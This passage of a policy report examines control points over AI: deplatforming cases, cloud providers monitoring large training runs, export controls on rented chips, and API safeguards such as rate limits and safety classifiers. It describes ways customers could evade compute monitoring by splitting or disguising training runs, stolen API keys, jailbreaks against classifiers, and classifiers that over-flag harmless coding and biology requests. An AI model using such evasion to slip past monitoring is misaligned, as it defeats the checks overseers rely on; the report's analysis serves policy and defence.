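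Apple then allowed developers to link to their own websites, but it charged 27% on purchases made there and showed users warning screens. In 2025 a federal judge found Apple in contempt of court, and an appeals court upheld the finding. The Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to review it. Apple argues that a court should not punish it for violating the "spirit" of an order, according to Law360's *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*. In November, 32 states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft urged the justices to uphold the contempt ruling, according to *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026). The hearing is set for 11 January 2027. Until then, US developers can link to outside payments without paying Apple, although Apple proposed a 15% commission in August.

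The EU has gone further by passing the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms (the law calls them gatekeepers) to allow rival app stores and to let developers point customers to offers elsewhere. The European Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 for restricting such offers. Apple announced another set of changes for apps in the EU in August 2026.

Apple's security argument has some merit, given what Google finds outside its own store, but it doesn't justify the fee on outside purchases. The US order left app review in place and dealt only with payments, so a regulator can apparently remove a gatekeeper's commercial advantage without removing the security check. Getting the gatekeeper to comply when a great deal of money is at stake is harder. Five years after the order, Apple and Epic are still arguing about what it required.

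### Parler, 8chan and Kiwi Farms

Parler was a social network, popular with conservatives, that removed as few posts as it could. It had rented its computing from AWS since 2018. On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol. On 9 January, AWS told Parler that it would suspend its AWS account at 11:59 p.m. on 10 January. Parler, which claimed 15 million user accounts, went offline that night.

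Parler asked a court to restore the service. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) was based mostly on the contract. Parler cited a clause that gave a customer 30 days to fix a breach. But the next clause let AWS end the agreement immediately if it had the right to suspend the customer, which it had whenever a customer was in breach. Parler did not deny the breach. It admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence, and blamed a sudden surge in users.

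AWS and Parler disagreed about how much warning there had been. AWS said it had raised its concerns repeatedly over several weeks, while Parler said AWS had seemed keen to expand their business together. Parler also accused AWS of favouring Twitter, which carried similar posts, but AWS did not host Twitter's main service. The judge refused to order AWS to take Parler back. This was a preliminary ruling about Parler's chances of winning, and it did not settle whether a day's notice was fair. The First Amendment did not help Parler either, because it restrains governments, not private companies. When *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reported the decision, Parler was still offline apart from a basic web page that it ran through a Russian-owned service.

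Cloudflare's position is different because it stores no content for most of its customers. It protects websites from attacks that flood them with traffic until they fail, so dropping a site doesn't delete it but leaves it open to attack. In 2017 Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, and in August 2019 it dropped 8chan, a forum that had apparently inspired the gunman in a mass shooting in El Paso, Texas. Matthew Prince, the company's chief executive, took little satisfaction in the second decision. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, he wrote that the Daily Stormer had soon returned with a competitor's help and that 8chan would probably do the same. He accepted that 8chan might not have broken the letter of the law, and added that Cloudflare "is not a government" and had no political legitimacy to decide what content was good or bad.

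According to Prince and Starzak in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, each decision also led authoritarian governments to make many more requests for Cloudflare to drop human rights organisations, often quoting the company's own justification. By August 2022 the company had concluded that it should not have the power to make such decisions. Prince and Starzak compared Cloudflare to a telephone company, which does not cut off a customer for saying hateful things, and to a fire department, which responds to fires regardless of the homeowner's character.

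Cloudflare kept to the policy for a few days, then blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users harassed people and had begun to make specific threats against them. In *Blocking Kiwifarms*, Prince wrote that Cloudflare had contacted the police in several jurisdictions, but the threats were growing faster than the police could act. He called the decision "dangerous" and asked others not to treat it as a precedent. He thought infrastructure companies and legal authorities lacked a procedure for making decisions quickly and with due process in emergencies.

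MidRange's *Regulation Without Regulation* objects that Cloudflare wanted to avoid decisions about content, as utilities do, without being regulated like one. The criticism is fair, but it supports Prince's point about procedure. Cloudflare at least published its reasons, including its doubts, whereas Apple dealt with xAI in private. Even when a company publishes its reasons, it still investigates, decides and carries out the penalty itself.

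### How far the comparison with AI goes

A company that serves an AI model through an API is in a similar position to these gatekeepers. It can quickly cut off a customer under a contract it wrote, and it may sell products that compete with the customer's. A bad change to a filter can affect every application built on the model at once, much as CrowdStrike's faulty update hit many of its customers at once. Parler's case suggests that a customer that has broken the contract can expect little help from a US court, even if losing the service threatens its business.

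The comparison with app review is much weaker. When an approved app starts behaving differently, the usual reason is that the developer changed it. Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 because their developers had changed them after approval. An AI model can become harmful without being changed, because its output is open-ended and depends on what each user asks. The same model might explain a poison to a nursing student and to a poisoner. Face-swap apps already have this problem on a small scale, since whether the result is a joke or abuse depends on the photograph. The 16 apps that refused only some of the researchers' attempts would have passed a short enough test. Testing before release is still worth doing, but somebody also has to check users' requests.

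Unlike an app store, an API provider can make that check, though the check is more intrusive than reviewing an app. AWS could show public posts by Parler's users to the court, but people generally expect their conversations with an AI model to be private.

How much a refusal achieves also depends on whether the customer can find a substitute. The Daily Stormer returned quickly because many companies sell protection and hosting, and one competitor advertised that it ignored legal process. Fewer companies offer the most capable AI models, so a developer that refuses a customer may be able to keep that level of capability out of the customer's reach, at least until another company matches it. If the developer refuses a legitimate customer by mistake, that customer also has fewer alternatives.

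## What can a cloud provider see and stop?

AWS could judge Parler by its public posts, but a cloud provider can see much less when a customer rents thousands of chips to train an AI model, because the customer's code and data are private. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers could still help governments regulate AI, much as banks watch for money laundering and airlines refuse to board certain passengers. Their proposal would apply only to developers of the most capable models.

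It gives providers four roles. As a securer, a provider protects its data centres so that nobody steals a model's weights. As a record keeper, it stores details of each customer's chip use so that investigators can trace who trained a model that did harm. As a verifier, it might check that a customer who declared several small training runs is not carrying out one large run. As an enforcer, it could refuse to start a very large run until the developer proves it has notified the government.

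Providers already keep billing records and close accounts. Their usual security would probably stop opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not a government's hackers. Verification is the hardest role, and enforcement often depends on it, unless the police or someone else tells the provider which customer to cut off.

### What shows from outside

A provider can learn a fair amount without opening a customer's files. The table summarises what Heim and colleagues found from privacy policies, public data and interviews with providers.

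| Information | What it reveals | How a customer could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who is paying and where they connect from | False details or documents |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | The most computing the customer could have done | Almost impossible with a single provider |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Whether the machines are working on one job, and how hard | By altering the software, usually at a cost in efficiency |
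| Activity inside each machine (only some providers collect this) | A closer count of the calculations | The same |
| Code, training data and the model itself | What the customer is actually doing | Providers don't normally look |

Large training runs have a recognisable pattern. In 2024, researchers expected such a run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with heavy traffic between the machines and little to or from the internet. Software trained to recognise patterns of this kind could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy on records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT.

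That result may not carry over to a commercial data centre. In most of this research, the researchers ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, so the jobs varied less than real customers' jobs would. Even with a 5% error rate, most of the jobs flagged could be false alarms. Suppose a provider handles 1,000 large jobs a year, ten of them training runs it must report. If the software wrongly flags 5% of the others, the provider will have about 50 false alarms alongside the ten real cases. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, using the software to check, and following up doubtful cases by hand.

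Encryption limits what a provider can see. Lu (2025) explains in *Compute Monitoring*, a student note in a Harvard law journal, that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt stored data, and that Amazon's and Microsoft's customers can keep the keys to themselves. But a processor normally has to decrypt data before working on it, which gives whoever controls the machine a chance to read it. Confidential computing prevents this by processing the data in an isolated part of the hardware. In Amazon's version, staff repairing a machine can use only a small set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

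The provider still knows how many chips it rented out and for how long. Confidential computing could also help with verification, because its hardware can produce evidence about a job without exposing the rest of it. For instance, a developer might prove that it ran a particular safety test or did not train on a particular dataset. These methods need the customer's cooperation, and as of 2024 nobody had fully tested them in commercial use.

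### A training run and a single server

Rental records alone are enough to reveal a very large training run. Developers measure training in operations, which are single additions or multiplications, and a US executive order of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and averages 40% of that because it spends time waiting for data and for other chips. The calculation is then:

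10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

A customer with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days. Heim and colleagues give a higher figure of around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% use, or 130 million chip-hours. Their estimate is generous, since that would be enough for about 1.6 × 10^26 operations at the speed assumed here. The provider would notice computing use on either scale.

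A cloud provider that notices heavy chip use would not necessarily know what the chips were being used for. A customer could use 10,000 chips for 290 days to train one large model or twenty smaller ones, or to run a popular chatbot. From the bill, the provider can work out only an upper limit on the size of any single job. It needs the traffic and power records to narrow down what the customer ran.

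Suppose fraudsters download an open-weight model small enough to run on one server with eight chips. If they keep the server busy for a year, they use about 70,000 chip-hours, a thousandth of what the training run took. The provider sees a customer renting one server, as a hospital or a games company might. It may be able to tell from the power use that the server is running a model rather than training one, but not which model it is or whether it is writing fraudulent emails. Heim and colleagues designed their scheme to exclude jobs this small, because they want providers to disregard the vast majority of what customers run.

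Larger deployments are easier for a cloud provider to see, since computing use rises with the number of copies of a model and how fast they run. But a service with millions of users is hard to keep secret, so a regulator probably wouldn't need a cloud provider to find it.

Renting out chips is therefore a much better control point for training than for deployment. The provider can do little about a small, harmful deployment until a victim, the police or a security researcher identifies the account. It can then shut down the server within minutes, but the fraudsters still have the weights and can rent another server elsewhere. A provider that sells access to a finished model has more control because it can check the requests.

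### Checking who rents the chips

In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks for large-scale computing. As Heim and colleagues describe them, a provider would verify the identity of any customer who wanted enough chips to train one of the most advanced models efficiently. The checks could show who was behind a large training run and help enforce export controls. They would be less reliable against a well-funded customer with convincing forged documents, which AI is making easier to produce.

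In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that might help with cyberattacks. In January 2024 the Commerce Department published a draft rule for sellers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), under which the reports would include the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Providers and their foreign resellers would also have to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small.

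This second requirement could have identified the fraudsters who used only one server, provided they were foreign and gave their real names. Critics, including an advisory committee on telecommunications security, thought that checking every foreign customer would do little against cyberattacks while harming privacy and making American providers less competitive. Heim and colleagues preferred checking only the largest customers, including American ones, which the draft left out. Under the executive order, American developers reported their own large training runs, and nobody was responsible for checking those reports against a provider's records.

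President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, including its instruction to report foreign training runs. The draft rule was also based on an older order from Trump's first term, and Lu still described the rule as a draft in autumn 2025. The US addressed rented computing power again in another rule in November 2026.

### Is 10^26 still the right threshold?

The figure of 10^26 was meant to spare the models of 2023 and catch the next, more dangerous generation, on the assumption that better models would need far more computing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, undermined that assumption in December 2026 when he disclosed, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*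 (2026), these lower-compute models included some that set new performance records, and Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms.

The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the total includes the later stages of training as well as the first. It calls this bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. One reply notes that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the line, since the claim is only about "most" models, and that the danger depends on how much computing the most harmful capabilities need. That caution is reasonable, but the rule would still miss most of a leading developer's new models.

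One remedy is to lower the threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations since June 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also said that relying on 10^26 had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the scope of regulation. On the assumptions used above, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours, or 1,000 chips for 290 days. A provider would still notice a customer of that size, but it would have many more customers to check, and more of them would be doing something harmless. Heim and colleagues had expected algorithms to improve and wanted the government to keep reviewing the threshold.

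The disclosure also strengthens the case for using providers' records. Outsiders had been overestimating the size of Anthropic's training runs. Developers generally keep such numbers secret from competitors, but a company that rents out the chips has an independent record of how much they are used.

### Splitting and disguising the work

A customer who wants to avoid attention could divide a training run among providers, as money launderers divide a large payment into small ones. The customer could rent 10,000 chips from one provider for 29 days, then copy the partly trained model to a second provider and continue there. After repeating this across ten providers, the customer would have done 10^26 operations, but each provider would have recorded only a tenth of them.

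Heim and colleagues propose that providers watch the rate of computing as well as the total. Each of the ten providers would see a customer using 10,000 chips, enough to cross the threshold in under ten months, and could ask questions in the first week. The customer could instead rent 1,000 chips from each of ten providers at once, but the chips would have to work together over long distances, and in 2024 training a large model still required them to be in one place. Providers could also compare records, but they would need a way to do it without revealing customers' secrets or breaking competition law.

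According to the paper, splitting a training run would also take more than ten providers, each with a great many chips, and few companies can supply so many. This argument depends on a threshold just above what today's models use and on the next generation needing about ten times as much computing. Neither condition held for most of the Claude models of 2026. A developer whose model needs 8 × 10^25 operations can train it with a single provider and stay under 10^26. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would force the same developer to use at least nine providers, which would restore much of the argument's force.

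A customer might also disguise training as another kind of work by running the chips below capacity or using unusual software. This wastes computing power, and on a job that costs tens of millions of dollars, the waste may deter a business but is less likely to deter a government.

Some developers own the data centres they use, or have a close partnership with the company that does, so they don't need to hide anything from the provider. Google, for example, would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that such companies have unusually strong reasons to collude in false reports, and suggest inspections, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for providers. Without such measures, the scheme would be weakest for some of the developers it was designed for.

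### Privacy and the US constitution

Customers may object to any scheme in which their cloud provider reports to a government. Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme would affect a small number of companies, not private individuals, and that providers could keep most records to themselves unless they suspected a violation. This argument is fairly convincing for very large training runs, but less so as the reporting threshold falls. It wouldn't justify looking for harmful use on single servers, where the provider would have to examine huge numbers of innocent customers. Foreign customers also worry that a government could use the same reports to spy on them.

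The US Constitution also sets limits. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable government searches, but courts have generally held that it doesn't cover business records people hand over to a company. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied this rule to the telephone numbers a person dials. Lu concludes that chip use, hours and payment details would probably fall under the same rule. Encrypted training data probably would not, because the customer has taken deliberate steps to keep it private and the Court has been more protective of digital data in recent cases. But no court has settled the question for cloud data, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encrypting something gives it no more Fourth Amendment protection than writing it in a foreign language.

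The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a company that examines its customers' files for its own reasons, but it does apply if the company searches mainly to help the government. Several appeals courts have treated internet companies' scans for images of child abuse as private searches, because the law requires companies to report such images when they find them but does not require them to look. By the same reasoning, a government could require cloud providers to report dangerous training runs that they already know about. A duty to search customers' data for such runs would be much harder to defend, especially as providers now promise not to look.

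Providers could raise their own objection under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts usually let the government require a business to disclose plain facts, such as the date of a training run and the number of chips. But Lu argues that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would be compelled speech, because courts have treated computer code as expression.

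The 2024 draft rule had a milder version of this problem. It called for providers to report models with capabilities that could assist cyberattacks, but did not explain how to recognise one. A provider can't tell from the number of chips and hours used. It would have to make a judgement about the model, which is harder to defend legally than reporting a fact, or look inside the customer's work, which may be encrypted. A rule based only on the amount of computing avoids both difficulties, but would miss any dangerous model that used less computing than the threshold.

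## Do export controls reach computing power that is rented?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced American AI chip could usually rent one in another country. The US had been tightening limits on chip sales to China since October 2022 through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Exporters need a BIS licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, but BIS did not consider renting out a chip to be sending any of these.

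### Why renting was not an export

In January 2009, BIS concluded that selling computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls. It did so in an advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about its regulations, and issued further opinions in 2011 and 2014. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), shipping hardware abroad was an export, and so was offering software for download there. But a foreign customer's use of software on an American server was not an export, provided the customer could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

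This is close to Shevlane's distinction between letting someone use a tool and giving them the information needed to copy it. The distinction suited software, because the main worry was that a foreign customer would keep a copy. It suits AI chips less well, because the US wants to deny Chinese developers the computing itself, and a customer who rents a chip gets nearly all of it.

The gap became harder to justify in November 2023, when BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips went to a third country. A Chinese company then needed a licence to put these chips in its own data centre in Malaysia, but not to rent them from a Malaysian company. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement was still in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

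### Four attempts to close the gap

In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that varied by group of countries, and it covered the weights of some AI models. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes its scheme for approving data centre operators. Companies from the US and 18 allied countries could apply for a universal approval, with limits on where they put their computing power. Companies from most other countries could apply for a national one. The rule would have limited renting indirectly, by controlling where large numbers of chips could go.

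Industry and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. BIS issued narrower guidance the same month. BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew both that a foreign data centre would use its chips to train models for Chinese companies and that those models would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The controls still did not cover ordinary commercial training.

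The third attempt came in January 2026, when BIS relaxed its controls on chip sales to China. It stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, and began to consider applications case by case. One condition, published in the Federal Register, was that the buyer use "rigorous" KYC checks to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. This condition made the Chinese buyer responsible for the checks and applied only to chips that BIS had licensed for China, so it did not cover a data centre in Malaysia.

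Congress has tried to address renting directly through the Remote Access Security Act. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet or through a cloud service. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored a Senate version, but in mid-November *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) still reported only that the bill had passed the House.

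### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect it of smuggling advanced Nvidia chips into China, which would have broken rules that already existed. The accusation does not concern renting out computing power.

The governments involved have confirmed investigations, but Tang reports no finding of guilt. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singapore's police inspected the company together. The US Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation. Singapore says it has looked into "potential false declarations" about servers that went to Malaysia and may have gone on elsewhere. Malaysia is investigating whether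 chips left the country.

The case became a political problem in November 2026, when Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. BIS released the new rule on rented computing power within days.

### The rule of November 2026

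The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it is binding while the public comments on it. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. Under an executive order, the rule uses the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence.

BIS attached a condition to the chips rather than declaring that renting is an export. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country now needs a licence if they know that it is going to a data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is a list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Indirect supply counts, so a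 Chinese company cannot avoid the rule simply by renting through an intermediary. BIS will decide applications case by case.

In export law, to "know" something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and a supplier can't avoid this standard by deliberately not asking. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The main test is where a company is based, so a data centre can usually apply it without reading the customer's data.

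The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000, and

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

Renting 750 H100s for a year would provide about 6.6 million chip-hours. On the assumptions in the previous section, that is enough for slightly under 10^25 operations, the lower reporting threshold that Anthropic had recommended. The limit is therefore fairly strict, although a Chinese developer could stay below it and still train a substantial model in about a year.

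Data centres that share resources and balance work between them count as one under the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS would treat them as one, and whether to separate the computing they do for Chinese customers. A customer who rents 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies may still avoid the rule, as with the split training runs that Heim and colleagues worried about.

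The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts to supply Chinese companies above the threshold after it receives its chips, whoever makes the change needs a licence. A data centre that was already supplying them has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". This threat should work on an operator that wants more American chips, but it is weaker against one that has all the chips it needs, because BIS can't switch them off.

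BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. This exemption is the only part of the remote-access control that depends on what the customer does with the chips, and a provider often can't see that. For example, a Chinese social media company could rent thousands of chips for recommendations and train a chatbot on some of them.

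A separate rule, meant to stop smuggling, now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers these countries unusually likely to be places from which chips are sent on to other countries. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the US are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and BIS threatens measures such as import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion.

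### A Chinese developer in Malaysia

The table shows whether anyone needs a US licence for newly shipped chips if a Chinese developer wants 5,000 H100s in Malaysia, which total about 80 million TPP.

| Arrangement | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| The developer buys the chips for its own data centre | Yes, because the buyer is Chinese | Yes |
| It rents them from a Malaysian company | No | Yes, because of the destination and the customer |
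| It rents them from an American company's data centre in Malaysia | No | Yes, because of the customer |
| It rents only 700 of them from a Malaysian company | No | Yes, but only because of the destination |
| It rents all 5,000 from a Malaysian company for a recommender system | No | Yes, but only because of the destination |

In the second arrangement, the Malaysian company used to order the chips as an ordinary Malaysian buyer. The developer could then log in from China and train a model on them, and under BIS's old opinions nothing had been exported to China. Now the seller has to ask who will use the chips before shipping them. If the Chinese developer will use them, BIS has to approve the sale.

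The destination requirement applies when chips move, so it matters little if the chips were in Malaysia before the rule. The Malaysian company could rent 700 of them to the developer without a licence. Moving the contract to a subsidiary in Singapore would not help the developer rent more, because BIS looks at the ultimate parent.

### Arguments over the rule

Renting computing power had become "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not import chips, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Anyone who supports limiting chip sales to China therefore has a strong reason to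 want export controls to cover rented computing power too.

The first reactions suggest that the rule will have some effect. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, told investors that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Alibaba, another large Chinese technology company, said the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad. Companies have reasons to exaggerate the harm a regulation does them, though listed companies also have reasons not to alarm their shareholders.

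Lau also expects Chinese companies to rely on Chinese chips in the long run, and analysts in China think the restrictions will speed this up. American chip makers, and the data centres that buy from them, would then lose customers for good. This objection applies to chip controls in general, and China was already developing its own chips before the rule. But it is stronger for rented computing power, because a provider can close a Chinese customer's account within minutes, whereas nobody in the US can close a data centre in China that runs on Chinese chips. By ending most renting, the US gives up a control point it might have wanted later. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how soon Chinese chips catch up. James Chai, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Chan, says that Chinese AI companies still depend heavily on Nvidia's best chips, which suggests that the rule will hurt them more at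 first than later.

Data centres will bear much of the cost of compliance. When the House passed its bill on remote access, the trade lawyer Scott Wise predicted in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that cloud companies would need to verify customers more thoroughly and document individual transactions. The November rule creates similar work, which a large cloud company can handle more easily than a small Malaysian one. The exemption for American companies in the five countries increases that advantage. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", and a data centre that had relied on the 2009 opinion could reasonably complain if BIS now treated its past business as suspect.

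In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was the first BIS rule they had seen that BIS did not write. That doesn't make the rule bad, but BIS staff will have to apply a text they didn't draft when they decide which data centres are linked, what counts as a recommender system and who gets a licence.

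### What the rule leaves out

The rule appears not to cover data centres inside the United States. If an American company buys chips for a data centre in Virginia, it doesn't export them, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country, so it doesn't trigger the new licence requirement. A Chinese company that rents those chips would still benefit from BIS's old opinions. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap if it became law. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule on foreign cloud customers would at least have required American providers to find out who those customers were.

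When BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, it also deleted the export control category that the rule had created for model weights. The government had never enforced that control, so deleting it changed little in practice, but it means the new rule covers chips and not the models that people train on them.

The largest omission is access to finished models. A Chinese company that wants to use an advanced American model does not need to rent 750 chips if it can send requests through the developer's API. It could also train its own model on the answers. None of the main changes that BIS lists in the rule covers such access, and the old opinions on remotely hosted software suggest that it is not an export. The US government did treat API access to two Anthropic models as an export in June 2026, but it did not make that a general requirement in November. For most models, the developer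 still decides whether to accept a Chinese customer.

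## What can a company control when it serves a model through an API?

A developer that serves a model through an API first decides whether to accept a customer. It can then limit the customer's usage, screen every request and answer, send some requests to a weaker model, keep records and eventually close the account. Most of the early controls work automatically and have mild consequences. The harsher controls come later because they require better evidence.

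### Keys, tiers and rate limits

Each request carries an API key, a secret string of characters that the developer issues to a customer. The key identifies the account and the models that account may use, and the API rejects any request without a valid key. But anyone who copies a key can use it. OpenAI lets business customers allow access only from approved internet addresses, as Ansari notes in *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls on AI models in use.

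A stolen API key is hard to spot because the requests appear to come from a customer with a good record. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse of AI models involved stolen business credentials, and that a developer can hardly detect such misuse without watching for unusual behaviour.

The account's usage tier determines how much the customer can send. OpenAI has six tiers, and a customer moves up by spending money, from $5 for the first paid tier to $1,000 for the highest. Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 requests and 30,000 tokens of input a minute, while its Tier 4 allows 4,000 requests and up to 10 million tokens. If a customer exceeds the limit, the API returns an error and the customer's software has to wait.

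Rate limits hinder people who need to send many requests, such as spammers or a company attempting distillation. They don't stop a single dangerous request, and even a limit of 50 requests a minute allows 72,000 a day. Limits depend largely on how much a customer spends, so a well-funded criminal can get a higher limit than an honest student, and can also open several accounts.

### Screening requests and answers

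A safety classifier checks what the customer is asking for. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It gave only vetted partners access to Claude Mythos 5, the same model without some of these safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes two-stage cybersecurity screening. A small detector called a probe checks all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. If the probe detects something suspicious, a second AI model examines the conversation, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block it. The second check takes more computation but has to run on only a fraction of requests.

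Anthropic tested the safeguards on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, or steps in the model's work. A classifier may need to see much of a task before flagging it.

Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in that test. In a bug bounty where people did try, more than 1,000 hours of testing turned up no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic acknowledged at launch that it probably couldn't rule out universal jailbreaks completely.

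### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains which requests the classifiers block. Requests range from harmless, such as fixing a web page, to harmful, such as combining several software flaws into an attack. In between are ambiguous requests, such as finding the vulnerabilities in a program, which could come from the program's owner or from a thief. The classifiers block harmful and ambiguous requests, along with some that are probably benign but close to the ambiguous ones. Anthropic calls this additional range the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

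With the margin in place, a harmful request may still be blocked even if an attacker disguises it to look somewhat more innocent. The margin also reduces what many jailbreaks achieve. A minor jailbreak lets through only requests in the margin or the ambiguous area, whereas a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

This is a sensible design, but the developer decides where the margin ends and real danger begins. At the end of June, Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then to be minor. One of these, by Amazon researchers, had led to the US government order that took the model offline. Anthropic's main evidence was that several weaker models could produce the same results. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless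 coding and debugging more often.

### What false alarms cost

As with software that looks for large training runs, even an accurate classifier mostly flags harmless requests, because harmful ones are rare. The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements of any real system. Suppose an API receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful. The classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

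Harmful requests flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99

Harmless requests flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000

Only about one flag in a thousand is correct. At two minutes per flag, a person would need more than 3,300 hours to check them all.

A wider safety margin makes this ratio worse. Suppose it raises the share of harmful requests caught to 99.9% and the share of harmless requests flagged to 5%. The classifier then produces about 500,000 false alarms and catches, on average, one more harmful request. That might be worthwhile if the request would have helped someone shut down a hospital, but it wouldn't be for most kinds of misuse.

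A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it cleared 95% of them and kept 99% of the true alarms, false alarms would fall from 100,000 to 5,000 and the API would still catch 98 of the 100 harmful requests. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first.

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct flags, and a session can contain many requests, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. The company admitted that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner. At first, the safeguards covered most requests related to biology and chemistry.

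### Sending a request to a weaker model

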